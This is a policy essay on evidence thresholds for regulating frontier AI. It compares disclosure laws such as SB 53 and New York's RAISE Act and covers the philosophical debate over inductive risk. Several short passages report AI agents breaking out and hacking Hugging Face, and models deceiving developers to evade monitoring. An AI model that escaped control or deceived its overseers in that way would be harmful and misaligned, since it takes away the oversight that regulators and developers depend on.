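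Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the objectives would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to carry out the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for those three companies, but not for a smaller developer that has made no such promise.

The other objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues agree that it could and that this can hurt companies. But they say this would happen only if the information persuaded people to go further, and that a democratic society hardly needs protection from knowing what it is consuming. Their reply is convincing if the information is accurate and rules expand only through persuasion. But an office that collects reports may also look for more work, whatever the reports contain.

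### Four measures compared

The cost-loss version of the threshold rule divides a measure's cost by the loss it would prevent, which shows how low the cost has to be. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. This number and the others in the table are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
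| Disclosure rule | 1 | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| Mandatory testing | 10 | 5% | 500 | 2% |
| Pause in development | 2,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 40% |
| Registration rule | 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 100% |

Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance that the danger is real should support disclosure and testing but oppose the pause, and so should someone who puts the chance at 35%. Much of the attraction of starting with cheap rules is that people can agree on what to do first even when their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than ten.

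The registration rule costs no more than the disclosure rule, but it prevents only a hundredth as much of the loss. Even if everyone were certain of the danger, it would only break even. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible. They may be right, but the rule still needs enough benefit to justify its cost.

The table counts only the loss that each rule prevents directly, and leaves out the value of the evidence it produces. Suppose officials put the chance of danger at 10%, so they won't order a pause. If the danger is real, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the register will reveal it in time and persuade them to pause after all. The pause would then prevent 5,000 units of loss at a cost of 2,000, a gain of 3,000. Multiplying that gain by 10% and then by 1% gives an expected gain of 3 units from a rule that costs 1. (This assumes that the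 register never causes a false alarm.)

The register is now worth the money, but only because what officials learn from it could persuade them to order a pause.

### Evidence without a disaster

Rishi Bommasani was first author of both the 2025 report by Newsom's expert group and the 2024 paper in which he and his coauthors called for strong evidence before highly committal policy. In the 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They wrote that policymakers can also use historical comparisons, models, simulations and adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

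The example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but it is a favorable case because physicists can calculate what a bomb will do from a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that there is no such theory for AI. A simulation in which an AI system evades its developers is weaker evidence than a calculation of a bomb's energy, though it may be enough to justify a measure that requires little evidence.

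The experts used smoking to show what happens when companies control the evidence. Cigarette companies confirmed the harm in their own research, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each pack saying smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack.

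Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and that outsiders have to verify what companies report. By their account, a stronger disclosure rule than the cigarette label could have changed smokers' behavior more, which is a warning for anyone who wants to start with cheap rules like the label.

Their recommendations resemble many of the 15 objectives. They wanted developers to publish more about their safety practices, security and testing, and about how people use their models. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average transparency score was 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on effects after release. They also suggested that whistleblower protections might cover more than lawbreaking, because a company may release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

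For incidents, they favored a system that requires developers to report and allows users to. They advised governments to begin with a narrow list of reportable harms, so that minor reports don't drown out serious ones, and to widen the list as they learn. California began with a narrow list, and by August 2026 the list had failed to cover a serious incident.

Bommasani and colleagues expect such rules to cost little, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use and developers have to report incidents only when they happen. But governments also have to review the reports. The experts cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyberattack reports will cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably far larger.

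The longer version of the 2024 paper, from July 2025, similarly proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm after release, and legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith. Outsiders often have to get around a model's safeguards to measure how easily people can misuse it. That usually violates the developer's terms of service, so the developer could ban or sue the tester.

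### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that he had used the California group's recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

SB 53 mostly regulates process. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defines such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The committee notes that the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

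Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law's text as published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

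New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took longer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that its broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

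The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law, but it gives the state more power to demand information. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may require further reports. Large developers must file disclosure statements every two years and pay for the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Legislators had already dropped a requirement to hire outside auditors. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has enacted a similar law.

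By early December 2026 these laws had given the public very little official evidence. New York's was not yet in force. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to file its first annual summary of incidents, which will not name companies, on 1 January 2027. The state's listing for that report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no earlier filing. The individual incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that oversees California's law, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

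The hearing followed the first major test of SB 53, when OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain how this could happen. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Regulators would often need a detailed report to know whether an incident met these conditions, but they receive one only if it did.

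The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it and OpenAI let outside investigators in. Mission Local reports that those investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. So where evidence was most needed, the law meant to produce it did not produce any.

This counts against how legislators wrote the law more than against starting with cheap rules. Arnold and Llerena would make developers report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas like cyberattacks, or that reveal a safety failure, even if nobody is hurt. They would also let regulators update the list and investigate serious cases. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice during an emergency and a full report afterward. In the table's terms, these changes would raise the share of the loss the rule prevents and the value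 of its evidence, for a small increase in cost.

### Promises that depend on evidence

A government can learn through process rules that an AI system is dangerous, but those rules don't settle what anyone should do about it. An if-then commitment settles the response before the evidence appears. The expanded version of the 2024 paper recommends arrangements like this, which governments already use in areas such as disaster policy. People who disagree about when the evidence will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does.

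Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how such a promise works. The company had committed to stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need these safeguards. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them, so it added them. They note that the model had helped users find biological knowledge with both peaceful and military uses, and look for sources of nuclear-grade uranium.

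None of this showed that Opus 4 could take a novice all the way to a working weapon. Anthropic acted on weaker evidence than the wording of its commitment required, which made sense if the safeguards imposed little burden. They included filters that check requests and answers for help with such weapons. In January 2025 Anthropic had reported that an earlier version of the filters made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and use about 24% more computing power. Most users would rarely notice such a filter, although a biologist with an innocent question might. Withholding Opus 4 altogether would have burdened users far more, so by the threshold rule it would have required stronger evidence.

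OpenAI took a more burdensome step in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its model Astra reached the company's critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own, and OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place.

In both cases the company wrote the condition, ran the tests and decided whether the model had met it. The company could also go back on its promise. The Future of Life Institute has warned that many leading developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to the public broadcaster KQED. SB 53 makes this harder by legally binding companies to the commitments in their published frameworks. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. A company under pressure to release a model might treat that as a minor expense.

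### Disclosure in place of protection

Some critics fear that process rules let politicians appear to have dealt with a danger when they haven't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies do what they promise. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state attorney general. Whistleblowers may help less than the law's supporters hoped, because late amendments narrowed the group it protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

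Bommasani and colleagues take this worry seriously and call it "transparency washing", a term they borrow from other scholars. They answer that disclosure is more likely to lead to accountability if the public can see the information and if governments plan in advance how they will use it. SB 53 meets these conditions only in part. Companies must publish their frameworks, but incident reports remain confidential, and the law does not specify what finding would lead to a stricter rule. A report that cannot change anyone's decision has almost no value, like the register in the earlier example.

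SB 53 also has supporters who want different things from it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call it a critical first step that should not be the last. They want California to strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. (One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 California report and has since joined Anthropic.) Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding technical mandates and approval before release, and for basing rules on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Supporters of this kind like the law partly because it isn't stricter.

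Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, California lost something by settling for SB 53, the lighter law. But Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law at all. A more useful test of starting with light rules is whether legislators repair them when they fail. Legislators were under pressure to do so by August 2026, when OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law's design allows for updates as threats change.

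### Large firms and small ones

Another criticism is that paperwork favors the companies that can best afford it. A rule that costs $1 million a year to comply with takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $1 billion and 10% from one that earns $10 million. Large developers might therefore welcome rules that merely annoy them but keep smaller rivals out.

Legislators in both states tried to prevent this by applying the heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, a developer that trains a model with enough computing power but earns less has to publish only a high-level transparency report, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. In New York, a developer can meet the equivalent requirement with a document that many developers already publish when they release a model, as Wiley notes. OpenAI's early opposition to SB 53 is also some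 evidence that it did not see the law as protection from competitors, although its later request for a stronger law may have had several motives.

The risk would grow if governments adopted all 15 of Casper and colleagues' objectives. Independent assessments are expensive, and a court comparing a small developer's documents with its peers' might treat the largest companies' practices as the standard. Governments could pay for some assessments or require them only for the most capable models.

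A revenue limit can exempt the developer of a small but dangerous model from the duties that would reveal the danger, a drawback like the one Newsom saw in SB 1047. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring incident reports from every frontier model developer, whatever its revenue. But the law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so a specialized model that needed much less would still be exempt.

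## Whether stakes belong in the science or only in the decision

When laws and promises depend on evidence, someone has to judge what the evidence shows. Hill wanted scientists to judge it on its merits and to consider the consequences only when deciding what to do. If that is possible, AI testers can report their findings and leave officials to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger. But philosophers had been arguing since the 1940s about whether anyone can keep the two steps separate. If nobody can, a finding that an AI system is dangerous already depends partly on an opinion about which mistake would be worse.

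### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known argument against keeping them apart in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). ("Qua" means "in the role of".) It has four steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
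3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared testing a drug for a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. The tester should require much more certainty about the drug. He also wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had wanted to be that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

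Carl Hempel coined the term "inductive risk" in 1965, the year of Hill's address, for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. According to Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Hempel thought both sides were partly right. A value judgment can't support a hypothesis, since wanting a drug to be safe is no evidence that it is. But nobody can write a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without saying how bad each kind of mistake would be.

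### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first step. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The physician needs to be surer than the vet, and the physician's standard would be too strict for the vet, so no single verdict suits both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should tell both how probable it is that the vaccine is safe, and let each decide. In the threshold rule, the scientist would supply p, and the physician and the vet would each supply their own F and M.

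His argument fits Hill's scale, because a government might use the same test of an AI system to decide both whether to require more reporting and whether to stop the system's release. A single verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" could not be right for both decisions.

Rudner had answered this objection before Jeffrey made it. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't accept that hypothesis either. In his example, people can be willing to bet four to one that the ice on a frozen lake will hold without first accepting a theory about the odds. Still, he counted Rudner's argument among the weightiest objections to his own view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that physics books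 print Maxwell's equations without probabilities attached.

Rudner has a point, since a scientist has to stop checking the probability at some point, and the stakes may affect when. But a small error in a probability usually does less damage than a wrong verdict. If the vaccine's chance of being safe is 88% instead of 90%, only someone whose threshold lies between the two will decide differently. Jeffrey's advice is harder to follow when nobody can estimate the probability to within a factor of ten, as with extinction by AI. Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's reply, and *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* concludes that Jeffrey's critics have not refuted his reply.

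### Standards internal to inquiry

Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that accepting one has to mean acting on it. Levi (1962), in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, argued that modern statistics is compatible with treating acceptance as a matter of belief. On his view, a mistaken belief harms the inquiry itself. Scientists want to avoid error and learn something informative, and they can balance these aims without considering anyone's health or profits.

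Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* explains the rule Levi later worked out. A scientist choosing among k possible answers picks a degree of boldness, b, between 0 and 1, and rejects every answer with a probability below b/k. Suppose the possible answers are "safe" and "dangerous", and an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of danger. With boldness of 0.5, the cut-off is 25%, so the evaluator rejects "dangerous" and believes the system is safe. With boldness of 0.1, the cut-off is 5%, so the evaluator suspends judgment.

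An official shouldn't just adopt the bolder evaluator's belief. In Levi's later work, people's full beliefs determine which possibilities they take seriously in practical decisions as well as in research. An official who fully believed the system was safe would therefore ignore a 10% chance of catastrophe. Levi may be right that scientists can settle their beliefs by their own standards, but the official still needs to know about that risk.

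### Three readings of the same rat livers

Douglas revived the debate in 2000 by looking at choices scientists make before they reach any conclusion. Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with the most toxic dioxin for two years and published the results in 1978. Regulators in several countries relied on the study. Pathologists examined the slides of the female rats' livers three times and counted a different number of rats with tumors each time.

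| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 reading, by Dow | 1980 reading, for the EPA | 1990 reading, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings show that the two higher doses caused tumors, but they differ on how many. At 10 nanograms, the share of rats with tumors was about 30 percentage points higher than in the undosed group in the first reading, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

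The 1990 pathologists were using a newer system for classifying liver growths, which may explain part of the fall. But the seven still disagreed about how to apply it, and they settled the doubtful slides by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. Researchers can often reduce this problem by hiding which animals received the chemical. That couldn't fully work here, because most of the doubtful growths were in livers that the higher doses had visibly damaged.

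The scientists also had to choose a model of what happens at low doses. Rats on the lowest dose had no more tumors than undosed rats, which might mean that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. But a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal an increase of one cancer per hundred, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

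Douglas argues that scientists who can foresee the consequences of such errors should consider them when making these choices. Many apparently do. She told MSUToday, Michigan State University's news service, that scientists writing about dioxin continually justified their scientific judgments by a concern about too much or too little regulation. In her view, the stakes can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but a scientist's values can't justify reasoning that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true."

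### Hedging until the choice no longer matters

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that scientists don't have to make these choices. They can report a range of counts instead of one, run the analysis with both models, and show how the result changes with the level of statistical significance. For the slides, *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* suggests counting every doubtful growth as cancerous and then counting none, which gives an upper and a lower bound.

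Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require scientists to give a probability. If they know too little to give one, they can say which outcomes they can't rule out, or admit that they don't know. He recommends weakening a claim until it is as well established as the toxicity of plutonium. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, scientists understand a process poorly and should say so. At the highest, they can give a full probability distribution. Betz also wants this for a political reason, because he thinks elected officials should decide how much risk a society accepts, not a handful of experts.

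Douglas had anticipated this reply. In a 2009 book that Betz quotes, she wrote that a scientist who describes the uncertainty must still decide that the description "is sufficiently accurate". Betz answers that this is true of some hedged claims but not of those that assert the least, which leave no doubt that matters in practice.

He is probably right about those, but scientists who weaken their claims also tell officials less. A report that an AI system may or may not be able to help build a weapon can't be wrong, but it is useless to officials. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. How far to hedge looks like one of them, since a scientist who hedges too much may leave officials without a warning they needed. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free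 Ideal* disputes Betz's main example, arguing that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgments in practice.

### What survives of Hill's separation

None of these philosophers would let scientists count the harm a hazard might do as evidence that the hazard is real. They keep that part of Hill's separation, and the threshold rule is consistent with it, because the severity of the two mistakes changes the evidence threshold but not the likelihood ratio.

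The separation also works when the evidence is overwhelming. No plausible view about the harm from a false alarm would have changed Hill's finding about the nickel refinery. Douglas agrees that scientists gain little from considering the consequences of an error they almost certainly haven't made.

It breaks down when scientists have to give a yes-or-no answer on doubtful evidence, or report a single count that depends on how they classified doubtful cases. Hill's closing section mostly avoids this problem, because he describes evidence as "slight", "fair" or "very strong" without giving a verdict. But his word "convict" is ambiguous. If he meant deciding to act, Rudner's argument doesn't apply to him, and if he meant finding a cause, he had conceded Rudner's point.

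### Measuring a result and declaring a danger level crossed

People who test AI systems face the same choice between describing evidence and giving a verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model "would significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm" compared with existing tools. Developers then test whether a model is approaching that level.

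Suppose evaluators ask 200 novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. Of the 100 who use an AI model, 30 succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 who use only a search engine. (These numbers are invented.) The evaluators can report that the model raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

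To say the model has crossed the danger level, they also have to decide how large an increase is "significant" and what to do when they are unsure. Suppose they settle on 15 points. This model counts as having crossed if they announce a crossing whenever the data can't rule out an increase that large, but not if they wait until the data establish one. The rule they choose depends on whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a miss. Anthropic leaned toward risking a false alarm when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

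People can also make this choice unknowingly when they adopt a definition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises evaluators to look, at a minimum, for "substantial" increases in risk over standard tools, and defines substantial as greater than detectable. What evaluators can detect depends on the size of the study, as it did with the 50 rats, so under this definition their budget would help determine which models count as dangerous. If the model really raised success from 20% to 30%, a study of 200 novices would fail to find a statistically significant difference more than six times in ten, while a study of 2,000 would almost always find one.

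Even the more modest report of a measured increase depends on judgment. Suppose the graders were unsure about eight more plans from the novices who used the model and two more from the others. Counting those ten as successes raises the increase from 10 points to 16, with an interval from about 3.5 to 28.5. The result is now statistically significant, although only the grading has changed. Betz's remedy works well here, because the evaluators can publish both figures.

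Evaluators also have to describe correctly what they measured. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a test in which a model receives code with a security flaw and uses the flaw to obtain hidden information. The test shows that the model can exploit a flaw, not that it can do original research into new ones. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) similarly distinguishes doing well on a mathematics test from being able to reason in general. A model may also do better when evaluators try harder to bring out its abilities, so a poor score shows only what they got it to do with that much effort.

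Someone still has to decide, yes or no, whether an if-then commitment's condition has been met before the commitment takes effect. Evaluators could publish the measured result and say separately whether it meets a standard that officials or the company set beforehand. A reader who thinks missing a danger would be worse than the standard assumes could then apply a different standard to the same result, as Jeffrey's physician and vet could.

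### Hidden stakes and hidden standards

If evaluators adjust their findings for the stakes without saying so, officials may count the same stakes twice. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, but a grader, an analyst and the author of the summary each double the odds in turn as a precaution. Officials then read that the chance is about 14%. If they have already lowered their threshold for restricting a model to 10% because missing a dangerous one would be terrible, they will restrict this model even though the evidence puts it well below that threshold.

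The bias can also run the other way. A developer that tests its own model would suffer much of the harm from a false alarm, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a missed danger. The developer's staff could classify every doubtful result as harmless without falsifying anything.

In both cases, people who discover the practice have reason to discount the next finding, even if it is correct. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* warns that if tests are overly strict, evaluators may have lost the public's trust by the time a real risk appears. John (2015), who studied research on neonicotinoid insecticides, argues that scientists should keep such values out of what they tell the public. That seems right for published test results, because their readers will disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

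Evaluators who claim to have made no value judgment can do as much damage. In the example with 200 novices, they might follow the usual convention and report "no significant increase". That convention limits false alarms to 5% but misses a real 10-point increase more than 60% of the time. An official who thought a miss far worse than a false alarm would probably not have chosen those rates, unless the danger seemed very unlikely to begin with. Rudner complained that scientists who make such choices without noticing leave an essential part of their method "scientifically out of control". Evaluators can at least publish the miss rate next to the result, so that officials can judge how much weight to give a finding of "no significant increase".

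## What a false alarm costs

Officials who know how often a test misses a danger still have to decide how much harm it would do to act on a danger that isn't there. Hill assumed that acting on a false alarm about the morning-sickness drug or the factory oil would do little harm, and that acting on one about household fuel would do more, but he offered no evidence. His assumptions can be checked, because Britain had already changed the oil and the fuel when he spoke, and American women lost access to a morning-sickness drug 18 years later.

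### Bendectin

Bendectin went on sale in the United States in 1956. It combined an antihistamine with vitamin B6, and by some estimates a quarter of pregnant American women took it at its peak. Its manufacturer was Merrell, whose application to sell thalidomide Frances Kelsey had refused to approve. Parents of children with birth defects began to sue in 1977. An FDA advisory committee reviewed the evidence in 1980 and found no link, though it asked for more research. In June 1983, shortly after a Washington jury awarded one family $750,000, the company stopped making the drug, although no regulator had ordered it to. It blamed the expense of insurance and lawsuits.

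The suspicion was almost certainly wrong. McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues pooled 27 studies in *Bendectin and Birth Defects* (1994). The odds of a malformation were 0.95 times as high for women who had taken the drug in early pregnancy as for women who had not (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.04). Separate results for limb, heart and other defects showed no clear increase. By a rough calculation, the main result is about 180 times as probable if the drug is harmless as if it raises the risk of malformation by 10%. A doctor who had put the probability of such an increase at 5% should have lowered it to about 0.03%, provided the studies didn't share a flaw.

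Neutel and Johansen (1995), in *Measuring Drug Effectiveness by Default*, found that as use of the drug fell in Canada and the United States, the number of hospital admissions for excessive vomiting in pregnancy per thousand live births rose. They estimated that the extra admissions from 1983 to 1987 cost about $73 million in the United States and $16 million in Canada. Kutcher and colleagues reported in 2003 that the American admission rate had doubled, while the rates of specific birth defects showed no change that matched the drug's disappearance. Comparisons over time can't rule out other causes, such as doctors becoming more willing to admit patients, and admissions data leave out women who were sick at home. Phillips and Goodman complain that health researchers who recommend policies sometimes count medical costs but typically ignore psychological harm and lost productivity.

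The loss may still be smaller than the admissions suggest. In the trial that supported the drug's return, 261 women took it or a placebo for two weeks. Persaud and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2018 and found that the drug beat the placebo by less than one point on a symptom scale from 3 to 15. The original investigators had set three points as the smallest difference that would matter to a patient.

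Hill's recommendation can still be right even though his reason for it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million women a year take such a drug, that withdrawing it would put 10,000 of them in hospital, and that the drug, if harmful, would cause 3,000 birth defects. If one birth defect is as bad as fifty hospital stays, withdrawing a harmful drug prevents harm equal to 150,000 stays and causes 10,000, so withdrawal is justified when the probability that the drug is harmful exceeds about 6.7%. Doctors who start from 5% would still need some evidence, but it could be slight, as Hill said, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

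Hill didn't consider how long a mistake might last. The FDA determined in 1999 that Bendectin had not been withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness, but no company sold the combination in the United States until the agency approved it again, as Diclegis, in 2013. In the invented example, thirty years off the market would mean 300,000 hospital stays.

### Spinning oil and smokeless fuel

Hill's factory oil had a real counterpart in Lancashire, where, as he mentioned in passing, people could get cancer of the scrotum from mule-spinning. A mule was a long spinning machine lubricated with mineral oil, and the men who tended it leaned across it all day in oil-soaked trousers. In 1922 two Manchester doctors, Southam and Wilson, reported that 69 of 141 patients with this cancer at the city's infirmary were mule spinners. A government committee blamed the oil in 1926. But regulations did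 not require mills to lubricate the spindles with highly refined white oil or with animal or vegetable oil until 1953.

Highly refined oil costs more to make, but a mill that changed its oil could keep its machines and its workers. Hill was probably right that a false alarm here would have done little damage. The alarm was correct, however, and spinners kept dying during the 27 years between the committee's report and the regulations. It is hard to tell how many lives the new oil saved, because the cancer takes decades to appear and mills were replacing spinning mules with other machines anyway.

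Hill's remark about domestic fuel describes what the Clean Air Act of 1956 already allowed. The London smog of December 1952 had killed about 4,000 people by the first official estimate and perhaps 12,000 by later ones. The Act let local councils declare areas where chimney smoke was an offence, so most households there had to give up ordinary coal. Householders could reclaim 70% of the reasonable expense of adapting a fireplace, but they paid the rest themselves and often had to spend more on fuel.

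London's air became much cleaner, but the Act wasn't the only cause. In *Trends in Smoke Concentrations before and after the Clean Air Act of 1956* (1973), Auliciems and Burton argued that smoke had been declining before the law and kept declining at much the same rate afterwards. People were moving to gas and electric heating, which many of them preferred. If Auliciems and Burton were right, the Act prevented less harm than its supporters thought, but it also took less away from people, since many would soon have given up coal anyway.

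Of Hill's three judgments about the harm of a false alarm, one looks about right, one was too low, and one may have been too high. He could not have learned this by studying whether the drug, the oil or the smoke was dangerous, because how much harm a restriction does is a separate factual question that needs its own evidence.

### What the paperwork costs AI developers

Estimates of compliance costs for frontier AI laws are few and rough. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, asked several language models to read bills as a compliance officer would and estimate the hours of work. For an early version of New York's RAISE Act, the estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one employee, and from about 300 to 1,600 hours a year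 after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $560,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with just over $500 million in revenue.

This evidence is weak because the numbers come from models reading a text, not from any developer's accounts. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be about 1% of revenue for the smallest developer that faces the law's main duties.

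Compliance costs are proportionally higher for cheap systems. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for a "high-risk" system, such as software that sorts job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

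Safeguards also cost a frontier developer more than paperwork does. In the month before it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse, a change that carried "real costs for us with customers", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did both voluntarily. A law that required such safeguards would cost developers far more than SB 53, which mostly requires them to describe their safeguards.

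### Costs outside the compliance budget

A rule that delays a model may also delay whatever people would have done with it. Supporters of AI think first of medicine, where the loss could be large. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay means 5,000 more deaths. But delaying a model by six months delays the treatment by that long only if the model is the only thing researchers are waiting for. New drugs also need years of clinical trials, which a better model can't simply skip. A disclosure rule that doesn't hold models back causes almost no delay of this kind, while a long pause could cause a great deal.

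The effect on competition is easier to study, because Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides something close to a test. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). The sites at first cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share relative to smaller rivals. By the end of 2018, the sites' use of suppliers had returned to its earlier level. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half.

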